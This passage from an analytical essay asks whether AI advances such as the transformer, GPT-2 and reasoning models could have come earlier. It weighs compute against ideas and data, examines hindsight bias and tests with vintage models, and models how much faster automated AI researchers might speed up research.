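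Josephson cites DeepSeek-V3 as a recent example. American export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, but the model's final training run took only 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which are weaker than H100s. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.8 million hours on H100s. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and the two models differ in many ways, so the elevenfold saving is rough. Still, it suggests that better ideas can replace a lot of hardware. But developing those ideas also took a lot of compute. By Barnett's estimates, the published experiments behind DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts and its memory-saving form of attention took 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total, almost as much as training GPT-3.

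Tom Davidson, who researches AI forecasting, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown. A leading laboratory's small experiment may use hundreds of H100s, far more than anyone had a few years ago. This is a good answer for the laboratories of 2025, but not for the transformer, which was trained on eight GPUs.

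### Predicting large runs from small ones

Small experiments can reveal an idea's value even if the idea doesn't work well in a small model. Researchers can train models of several sizes, plot how the loss falls and see which method's line is steeper. The MIT group found the transformer's steeper line this way with runs under 10¹⁸ FLOP. Another example, from the discussion of Josephson's essay, is that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But that prediction was for a single recipe, and predicting which of two recipes will work better is harder.

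Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used training runs to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. Their rule favoured larger models too strongly, and researchers corrected it only in 2022, with a study that took about 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's training compute. The MIT group calculates that the original and corrected rules are almost equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and differ more at larger sizes, so nobody could have noticed much waste without training larger models.

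Even this error was only partly due to a lack of compute. Later studies traced it to the small size of the models and to two choices of method. Kaplan's team left some parameters out of its count and used the same warm-up period (the early phase of training in which the corrections gradually become larger) for every run. More careful work on the same machines could have fixed both of these choices.

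Drawing such lines is a technique that someone had to think of. A group with a few graphics cards in 2012 could have trained networks of five sizes and compared the slopes. Researchers who did this routinely would have been much less likely to discard an idea whose benefit depends on scale, so poor experimental practice explains part of the apparent shortage of compute.

Small runs don't always show which ideas will work at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Laboratories therefore need large runs to rule out ideas that work only at small scale, as well as to find ones that work only at large scale. A loss curve also reveals little about RLHF or reasoning, which need a capable model to work on. Epoch AI thinks people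 could have had, or did have, the ideas for both at a smaller scale, but had to scale up to see whether they worked. Reasoning best supports the view that compute was the constraint, because an experimenter has no trend to extrapolate from a model that never finds a correct answer.

### Ideas that came long before their use

MIT FutureTech argues that many of the foundational ideas in AI date from the 1950s and 1960s and had to wait for hardware. It also argues that algorithms are "downstream of compute", because better machines would have produced impressive results sooner, attracted more people and revealed which directions were promising. The first claim implies that people didn't need the hardware to have those ideas, so the two claims are compatible only if compute matters mainly for recognising which ideas are good.

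The history partly supports this. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that statistics could predict English text one piece at a time. Forty years later IBM began work on its statistical translation system, Candide, using the digitised records of the Canadian parliament. Shannon could not have built it, since he had neither the computer nor the text. Mixture of experts goes back to 1991 but saves the most compute in networks far bigger than anyone could train then. Hardware is a good explanation for both delays.

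The compute needed to find an idea is a poor explanation for why backpropagation came late. Researchers discovered early versions of it several times before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. A PDP-11 from the 1970s can train a tiny network with it in a few minutes, so someone could have given a convincing small demonstration a decade earlier. A useful application would have been much harder, given that LeCun's digit reader took three days to train even in 1989. Dropout is an even clearer case of an idea that compute did not delay, since it would have helped LeCun's network but was still new in 2012.

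MIT FutureTech also quotes two researchers, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who complained in 1990 that slow computers kept neural networks small. Their complaint is valuable evidence because they made it at the time rather than in hindsight. But it is about network size, and dropout shows that there were still good ideas to find for small networks.

People remember the old ideas that eventually succeeded, but plenty of others from the same years never did. A researcher in 1991 had no good way to tell that mixture of experts would succeed. So even if an idea succeeded after years of neglect, that is weak evidence that the field was foolish to neglect it.

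### How many ideas were left to find?

The amount of compute the search needed also depends on how many important ideas there were. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks there were few. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The usual estimates are much higher, with efficiency doubling every six to eight months.

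Byrnes divides the rest of the progress into innovations that let models handle longer texts, better use of particular chips, better data, and methods like RLHF and reasoning, which add new abilities and are hard to express as savings in compute. The gains from using chips better are limited, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip, and engineers have to repeat much of the work whenever the hardware changes. He also argues that the usual estimates count the transformer repeatedly. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so bigger training runs can look like better algorithms even if nobody has invented anything.

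Byrnes uses this history to compare two views of research. On one view, people who work on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best results that their hardware and data allow. On the other, many improvements remain to be found, and finding them takes thousands of person-years of skilled work. Byrnes leans towards the first view, which he loosely associates with Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could get close to the state of the art in about three years.

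The late correction of Kaplan's rule fits this view. Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that researchers found it soon afterwards. If the field usually makes discoveries this soon after hardware makes them useful, faster thinking would not have sped it up much.

However, the evidence is thin. Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models and wrote the post quickly, and he raised his main estimate from 3–5 to 10 after readers commented. His account also excludes new paradigms, so it doesn't settle whether the transformer had to wait for better hardware. Christiano's thought experiment gives the students modern machines, so even if he is right, it doesn't show how far they could have got by thinking harder with the machines of 1990.

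### Progress that came from better data

Much of the progress that both sides of this argument tend to credit to faster machines and cleverer algorithms may have come from better training text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that extra compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI is inclined to agree, partly because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough as algorithms to account for the enormous gains some estimates imply.

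Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The text collections ran from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens and imitates GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select web pages likely to improve a model.

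| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving in compute | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Better model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Multiplying the two separate savings would give a 44-fold saving, so either the gains overlap or the separate estimates are too high. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but this doesn't establish how the savings in compute combine.

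The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the result may not hold for bigger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model must learn selectively, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. An earlier comparison, which the MIT group cites, supports their caution. In its runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. The results also depend on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText on questions where knowledge of ordinary English prose helps.

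Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on models. Much of it kept training stable as networks grew and spread over more chips. This let researchers use more compute, a benefit that doesn't show up as a saving when every run is small.

Better data is a difficult case for the view that compute held the field back, because experiments that take little compute can reveal much of its value. AlexNet's two gaming cards could have completed one of the largest runs in this study in about four months. Better data is also a difficult case for the view that the field lacked brilliant insights, since filtering web pages mostly takes patience, labour and a willingness to try things. Finding the best filter can still take a lot of compute, and one data study in Barnett's list, on finishing a training run with high-quality text, used more than 10²³ FLOP. The first large gains took much less.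 In 2019, someone with a small model and a modest budget could probably have improved the model more by sorting web pages than by redesigning the network.

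## Hindsight bias and how to test for it

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once one knows an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. It can distort any claim that an advance in AI could have come earlier, because everyone who makes such a claim knows which ideas worked. For example, sorting web pages was one of many reasonable things for a researcher to try in 2019, but it now seems obviously better than redesigning the network.

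### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reported the classic experiments. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they knew little about. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men but were fighting in their own mountains, while the British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students then estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

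One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as true, so three of these groups read something false. Students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons across the passages, people who read an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who read no ending. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

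The ending also changed which facts students thought were relevant. According to the passage, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this fact 5.78 if they had read that the British won, 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkas won, and 4.28 if they had read no ending.

Some of the shift could be sensible, since learning who won a war teaches a person something about wars of that kind. But Fischhoff also asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, the increase was 8.7 points. These were errors even if the students had learned something from the outcome, because the task was to describe the judgement of someone who didn't know it. Similarly, the transformer's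 success is good evidence that the design was sound, but not that people in 2010 could have known this.

The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three replications. One, with 890 participants, found the bias again, and the other two did not. Fischhoff's passages were about a war, a riot and two therapy patients, so we can't use his results to decide how many years to subtract from an estimate about the history of AI.

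### How an invention comes to look easy

Fischhoff compares thinking backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost. Published histories of an invention similarly follow the work that succeeded and mostly leave out the same people's failed attempts, so the search looks much shorter than it was.

Later knowledge also shapes the details of the training recipes people imagine. Someone who imagines training GPT-2 in 2005 usually assumes a good learning rate, a good batch size and a network that trains stably, all of which took other people's experiments to find. Schulman explicitly assumed "full hindsight" when he said that a few people could have matched GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. A low-compute recipe for such a model would include the right balance between model size and the amount of training text, which is trivial to apply but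 took about 10²³ FLOP to find.

The goal may also seem more certain than it was. In dynomight's story, the Romans sail because they know that Gold Island exists. Besiroglu made a similar point about reasoning models, which would have looked out of reach in 2015. Even someone who had the whole design might not have known what it was good for. Gwern derives the network step by step in *You Could've Invented Transformers*, then says at the end that readers would probably still be surprised by what it can do with billions of parameters.

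Hindsight can also mislead people who think compute was the limit. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", because whatever happened comes to look as if it had to happen. For example, hindsight can make AlexNet look like the inevitable result of cheap hardware, because it appeared a few years after graphics cards became easy to program. But AlexNet also depended on ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li kept building after a mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. If she had taken that advice, researchers might have had the same graphics cards but no such dataset for years.

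### A search among 200 ideas

Knowing which idea works can save years of testing. Suppose 200 ideas look equally promising, only one of them works, and each test takes a month on a laboratory's only machine. Someone who doesn't know which one works will need 100.5 months on average to find it, or more than eight years, compared with one month for someone who does.

Now suppose the researcher thinks ten times as fast, while the machine runs at the same speed as before. With N ideas and a thinking speed of s times normal, the average search takes

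expected time = (N + 1) / 2 × (thinking time per test / s + machine time per test)

| Who is searching | Average time to find the idea |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows the answer | 1 month |
| An ordinary researcher | 8.4 years |
| A tenfold faster thinker, if the whole month is machine time | 8.4 years |
| A tenfold faster thinker, if 10 of the 30 days are thinking and programming | 5.9 years |
| The same, if better thinking also rules out half of the wrong ideas on paper | 2.9 years |
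| An ordinary researcher with ten machines, if the whole month is machine time | 10.5 months |

If testing is nearly all machine time, thinking faster saves almost no time by itself. If a third of each month is spent thinking, thinking faster saves only two and a half years, and less if the ordinary researcher prepares one test while another is running. In this example, better judgement about what to test saves more time than faster thinking, and ten times the hardware saves the most.

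Several groups searching at once would make the invention look easier than it was. If ten groups each tested the 200 ideas in their own random order, the first to succeed would take about 19 months on average. Its members would accurately remember how long their own search took, but the ten groups together would have run nearly 190 tests by then.

Assuming that all 200 ideas look equally good makes the search seem harder than it is, because researchers learn from partial success. Suppose a design depends on ten yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,024 combinations. If only the exact combination works, the search takes almost 43 years on average at one test a month. If each right choice helps a little by itself, a researcher can test them one at a time and finish in about ten months. The transformer was closer to the second case, because attention and residual connections had each proved useful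 before anyone combined them.

### Ideas that people did have early

If somebody wrote an idea down decades before it became useful, the claim that people could have had it then isn't hindsight bias. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962, as MIT FutureTech notes. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman proposed that a recurrent network could predict the next piece of a text, the task OpenAI later used to train GPT-2. The question is why so little came of these ideas at the time. Rosenblatt lacked a good way to train a deep network, which was partly a missing idea. Elman's network already had a training method, but a useful language model would have needed far more text and computing than he had.

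Independent rediscovery is even better evidence, because it shows that an idea did not depend on one person's luck or genius. Suppose three groups independently have the same idea within ten years. That is about one discovery every three years, so without the first group the idea would probably have come about three years later. This is only a rough estimate because there are so few cases, but it is based on what people did rather than on how easy the idea looks now.

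The timing of repeated discoveries also matters. The early discoveries of backpropagation were spread over years, so the difficulty of thinking of it can't explain its whole delay. When several discoveries fall close together, something has probably just changed. Several teams were replacing recurrence in 2016 and 2017, shortly after attention had worked well in translation, but also while graphics cards were getting much faster. Their timing therefore doesn't settle whether a new idea or new hardware made the transformer feasible.

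Counting early discoveries is also prone to hindsight bias. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who accused historians of "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". The fast weight programmers of the early 1990s resemble attention to someone who knows what attention became, but a reader in 1995 could have found just as many hints of designs that led nowhere. To count fairly, researchers would decide in advance how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, then have people judge the old papers without knowing which ideas later succeeded.

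### What people wrote at the time

Statements made before an advance avoid much of the hindsight bias, because the people who made them did not know how things would turn out. In 1990, for example, Widrow and Lehr complained about slow serial computers, which do one operation at a time. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and training time limited AlexNet's size.

Such testimony is biased toward compute, however, because researchers notice when their computers are slow but can't notice the absence of an idea that nobody has had. No one in 1990, for example, could have complained that the field lacked dropout. Complaints about hardware are therefore good evidence that more compute would have helped, but they do little to show that better ideas wouldn't have. Records of failed experiments would be more informative because they would show how many directions people tried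 and why they gave up, but researchers seldom publish them.

Written forecasts are another kind of early record. Fischhoff describes a study of predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterward, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the others.

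Inventors' recollections deserve the same caution. Noam Brown's account of his late 2021 conversation with Sutskever about reasoning comes from memory. Brown's remark in February 2023 that the problem was still open is stronger evidence, because he made it before anyone had released a reasoning model. Numerical forecasts would be better still, but Gwern knows of none for what GPT-3 would be able to do. Such forecasts would help establish whether a funder who refused to pay for a giant language model was foolish or had no way of knowing, though they would not show whether hardware or ideas were the limit.

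### Models trained only on old text

People can't forget the transformer, but one could train a language model only on text from before 2017, when the transformer was published, then ask it for better network designs and see whether it proposes anything similar. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by the AI researcher Owain Evans, suggests two less demanding versions. One measures how much probability a model trained on everything up to a new idea assigns to the text describing that idea. The other gives the model hints and checks whether it can fill in the rest.

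In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, around a fifteenth of GPT-3's compute. They propose testing whether such a model can come up with inventions made after its cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they report no results from that test.

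They did measure how surprising the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. That suggests some grasp of an inverse operation, but inventing the computer would take far more.

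Keeping later knowledge out of old text is hard. Old books can carry modern introductions, and library records can have wrong dates. Despite the filtering, the 13-billion-parameter model contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and treats a right answer about an event after the cutoff as a warning sign. Old text is also harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that learning from text produced by conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as learning from the same works typed out by people, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A vintage model may therefore fail to invent something simply because it is weak.

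For the transformer, a model with a 2016 training cutoff would be more useful than one with a 1930 cutoff. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents a model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web text from no later than that year. These models fill in missing words but don't write research proposals. Researchers could still use the 2016 model to measure how unexpected the transformer paper's text was, though a new idea in familiar words might look unsurprising.

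An easier approach is to tell a modern model to use only what was public before a given year and to assume that it never learned the rest. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines such prompts. Fischhoff gave his students much the same instruction, and they could not follow it. A prompt leaves the later knowledge in the model, so a "reinvention" under such instructions would be poor evidence that the idea could have been found earlier.

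### What hints are worth

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead used training to remove the knowledge from models. They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's for finding shortest routes and Strassen's for multiplying matrices. For each algorithm, they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The model then had to solve programming problems that called for the algorithm, with no hint, a general hint, or a step-by-step explanation. It could run its code and received feedback when it failed.

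| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The numbers are success rates averaged over the 20 algorithms. Without hints, no model recovered Strassen's algorithm or eight of the others. With step-by-step hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B recovered all 20 at least once. A general hint added only 5 to 9 percentage points, and the step-by-step details added about 33 more. That fits the worry about recipes, because someone who imagines an early inventor with "just the basic idea" may be supplying most of the answer without noticing.

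Even without hints, the model knows that a solution exists, because the problem for Dijkstra's algorithm asks it to invent a method that runs within a stated number of steps. The real inventors had no such assurance. Traces of the forgotten algorithms may also remain in the models, which would make reinvention look easier than it is. But these are small models, and a larger one might have found more. Feedback kept the models working longer and raised their success rates, but in the team's comparison it did not lead them to any algorithm they could not find without it.

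Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to AI research. In *Reconstruction*, they gave models the titles and abstracts of the works that a new paper cites, and asked for five guesses at the paper's main idea. Other models judged whether each guess matched. On 120 papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, had 8.2% of its guesses judged correct. A pipeline in which four models criticised one another's guesses and chose the best reached 22.9%. It reached 19.7% on machine learning papers that became public after 22 March 2026, which the models were unlikely to have read.

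These rates probably overstate how well the models could have foreseen the ideas. Researchers choose their references after they have the idea, so the list already picks out the few relevant works from many thousands. That gives the models some of the benefit of hindsight. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, quoted by Fischhoff, observed that people can tell relevant signals from irrelevant ones much more easily after the event. The judges were also language models that often disagreed, and nobody had yet checked their verdicts against human ones. Memorisation may be a smaller worry. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published findings, found no consistent advantage on papers from before a model's cutoff, though its samples were small.

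None of these projects has yet reported asking a capable model trained only on text from before 2017 to propose new architectures, which would be the most direct test of whether the transformer could have come earlier. If the model failed, that would mean little unless it was good at research in general. If it proposed the transformer, that would show that the idea was within reach of someone who knew the literature. But if the transformer were one of 200 proposals, a laboratory would still have had to find out which one worked. That might have been feasible in 2015. Training each design would have taken about ten days on a K40, so 20 cards could have trained all 200 once in 100 days.

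## From years of delay to a speed-up from faster thinking

Testing those 200 designs would have taken 100 days however fast the researchers thought, but someone who already knew which one worked would have needed only ten. People often overlook this difference when they use history to forecast. GPT-2 came 14 years after BlueGene/L was fast enough to train it, and having the full recipe from the start would have saved those 14 years. Researchers who thought ten times as fast would still have had to find the recipe, so the delay doesn't show that they would have saved most of that time.

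Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. A rival with the finished recipes could have skipped much of the remaining spending. Faster thinkers without those recipes would still have had to run experiments, though perhaps fewer.

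Companies that follow the leaders don't have to work out all of the methods themselves, so we would expect them to spend a larger share on final training runs. The Chinese company MiniMax fits this prediction, having spent about 23%, but its competitor Z.ai spent only 12%, hardly more than OpenAI's 10%.

### Three models of a delay

The simplest model treats the delay as a period of thinking plus a period of waiting:

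T = W + H / k

T is the delay in years once people think k times as fast. H is the number of years the thinking took at ordinary speed, and W is the number of years spent waiting for experiments to finish, hardware to become affordable, or people to label data. The research speed-up for a single advance is the original delay divided by T.

If GPT-2's 14 years had all been spent thinking, thinkers who were ten times faster would have needed 1.4 years. If 80% of that time had been spent waiting, they would have needed about 11.5 years, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. Even infinitely fast thinkers would have had to wait 11.2 years.

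Adding the two periods assumes that nobody could do the thinking during the wait. In a second model, researchers think while hardware improves, and the advance arrives when both are ready:

T = max(W, H / k)

By 2015, an ordinary laboratory could train the smaller 2017 transformer in about ten days, so suppose that such laboratories could first run the necessary experiments then, ten years after BlueGene/L. If the thinking took the full 14 years, people who thought ten times as fast would have finished it in 1.4 years and then waited until 2015 for the hardware. The advance would have taken ten years instead of 14, a speed-up of 1.4, and people who thought only 1.4 times as fast would have achieved the same.

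| How the 14 years passed | Delay with tenfold faster thinking | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All thinking | 1.4 years | 10 |
| Half thinking, half waiting, one after the other | 7.7 years | 1.8 |
| 80% waiting, one after the other | 11.5 years | 1.2 |
| Both at once, with cheap experiments after 10 years | 10 years | 1.4 |
| Both at once, with cheap experiments after 14 years | 14 years | None |

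Both models treat waiting as fixed. In a third model, thinking can partly replace compute, because people who choose their experiments better need fewer of them and don't have to wait for hardware to become as cheap. If better choices cut the compute needed for the search by a factor s, and a dollar buys g times as much compute each year, then

T = W − ln(s) / ln(g) + H / k

as long as some waiting remains. The result depends heavily on how fast hardware is improving. Barnett's recent figure for g is about 1.3. Between BlueGene/L in 2005 and Titan in 2012, the peak speed that a dollar could buy rose about 220-fold, which is a factor of 2.2 a year. The table starts from the case in which 80% of the delay was waiting.

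| Saving in search compute | Delay if g is 1.3 | Speed-up | Delay if g is 2.2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 years | 1.2 | 11.5 years | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 7.3 years | 1.9 | 10.1 years | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 5.2 | 8.6 years | 1.6 |

Good judgement about experiments would therefore have saved fewer years between 2005 and 2012 than it would now. Back then, someone who wasted two-thirds of their compute could make up for it by waiting about 17 months for cheaper machines. Compute now gets cheaper more slowly, so making up for the same waste takes about four years.

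Nobody has measured how much compute better thinking can save. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers about whether labour can replace compute, depending on whether they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports informal estimates from interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined a company in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast. Two expected better-designed experiments to speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10–15%, while two others expected a factor of between 2 and 5. One sceptic argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another researcher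 thought a few experiments provide most of the value, so better choices could find more of those.

### What counts as faster thinking

The factor k combines researchers' speed, their number and the quality of their judgement, which are not interchangeable. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, separates the three in a thought experiment about an automated company. The company has 200,000 AI researchers instead of 4,000 human employees, and each is as good as the best human researchers. They think 50 times as fast as people, and a factor of about three in that speed comes from working around the clock.

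Greenblatt and Lifland treat the 50-fold increase in staff as worth much less than a 50-fold increase in speed. They raise the 50 to the power of 0.3, which gives a factor of only 3.2. Extra researchers may repeat one another's work, and some steps can't start until others are finished. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity would not double in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team. The engineers would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

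Trammell argues that research speeds up only as far as people can divide the work and combine the results. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies share biases, so they are more likely to all overlook the same idea.

More researchers also need more machines, and researchers who think faster still wait just as long for each result. Only better judgement also saves machine time, because it lets researchers rule out bad ideas without running experiments.

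The earlier cases reward these abilities unequally.

| Advance | What would have helped most | What would still have taken time |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Speed, since a small network was enough to test it | Runs of several days on a 1989 workstation |
| AlexNet | Judgement, to see that a million labelled photographs were worth collecting | Labelling them, and waiting for programmable graphics cards |
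| Planning in poker | Judgement, to try planning during play instead of larger models | About a year of development |
| The transformer | Speed, once attention had worked in 2014 | Training runs of a week or more |
| Better training text | More researchers, who could sort and compare many sources at once | Training small models on each source |
| GPT-2 | Judgement, to see that a much larger model was worth training | Finding the transformer, and persuading a funder |
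| ChatGPT | Judgement, to train on conversations | Rounds of human ratings, and the decision to release it |
| Reasoning models | Speed, and judgement about how important the first results were | Training a strong enough base model |

Judgement appears most often in the table, but hindsight probably exaggerates its value, because the table assumes that the person chooses correctly, and better judgement only makes that more likely.

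### If slower researchers would be much worse

Greenblatt and Lifland use their automated company to argue that faster thinking would help a lot. They compare a normal AI company with a slow one that has the same total compute but only a week to work instead of a year, 800 employees instead of 4,000, and nobody better than today's median researcher. They guess that the normal company could match the slow company's progress in at most a tenth of the time. They argue that if having slower and fewer researchers is that much worse, the automated company should be at least ten times as fast as the normal one. Their best guess is about 20 times.

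In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a shorter version of the same argument. They think progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, and take this as a reason to expect that a large increase in researchers' number or speed could matter too.

This doesn't have to follow, because a field can depend heavily on its researchers and still gain little from faster ones, as the first two delay models show. In the first, if 80% of GPT-2's delay was waiting, researchers who thought ten times slower would have taken 39 years instead of 14, or 2.8 times as long, while researchers who thought ten times faster would have finished only 1.2 times as fast. In the second, where experiments became cheap after ten years, the slower thinkers would have taken ten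 times as long and the faster ones would have finished 1.4 times as fast.

Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this possibility with a farmer who would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the compute used for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without becoming useless for lack of researchers. They also think it would be a coincidence if people thought at just the speed where thinking faster stops helping.

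A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* objected that the ten-million-fold figure measures the wrong thing. The commenter argued that progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew along with the hardware, so the number of such experiments did not rise nearly as much. This weakens the historical argument, but the coincidence is still a fair point against anyone who is certain that faster thinking would gain almost nothing.

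### Does the past resemble the future?

Much of the delay before GPT-2 came from indifference and lack of money. If good results attract people and money, as dynomight argues, faster thinking would also have shortened some of the waiting. Suppose 4 of the 11.2 years of waiting were spent convincing funders, and faster research would have convinced them in one year. GPT-2 would then have taken 8.5 years, a speed-up of 1.65 times instead of 1.2.

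This is a good reason not to treat all waiting as fixed, but there are limits to what faster thinkers could have achieved. They would have needed results to show, and the transformer looked only slightly better than its rivals in runs small enough for a cheap 2005 machine. Even after GPT-3's public success, other companies took one to three years to act on it. Automated researchers may find it easier to raise money. One person Forethought interviewed expected a company with abundant AI workers to put some of them to paid work and buy more compute. Factories would still need time to make the extra chips.

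Today's laboratories also have far more compute per researcher than those of 2005, so thinking may now be the scarcer input. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. At 30% utilisation, half of those chips could do about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Divided among 4,000 people, that would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, about 40 million times what one of the 2005 graphics cards could do in a year.

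With that much compute, each person could repeat all the published experiments behind the transformer 50,000 times a year. A hardware shortage can hardly hold back ideas that need such small tests, and several of Forethought's interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments. Faster thinkers should therefore find such ideas much sooner than people did in 2005.

But the compute used in experiments has grown too. If Barnett's trend continues, the published experiments behind a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and each person would have enough compute for only two such sets a year, with none left for failed experiments or final training runs. One interviewee said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

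The interviewees expected 900 times as much thinking to make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. In the first delay model, this implies that waiting takes up 5% to 50% of current research time, well below the 80% assumed for GPT-2. These guesses are weak evidence, especially since they come from only five people, whom Forethought found through its own contacts and thinks represent researchers who expect fast progress. Still, they are a reason not to apply the pessimistic GPT-2 figure directly to a modern laboratory.

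If the remaining ideas take more thought to find than those already found, H rises and faster thinking helps proportionally more, although everyone progresses more slowly. If 80% of GPT-2's delay was waiting, for example, doubling H would raise the speed-up from 1.2 to 1.4. If the remaining ideas need larger experiments, W rises and faster thinking helps less. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can already take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of that waiting by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

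If the compute a dollar buys grew more slowly, finding ways to test ideas with less compute would save more time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that better algorithms have historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may limit this growth. If a dollar bought only 10% more compute each year, an idea that cost three times too much to test would have to wait more than 11 years. Researchers who found a way to test it with a third of the compute would avoid that wait.

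Some kinds of work need little compute. One interviewee's examples were better prompts, software that lets a model use tools or work in steps, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task). The interviewee thought a shortage of skilled people limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does. In robotics and biology, by contrast, researchers have to wait for results from the physical world.

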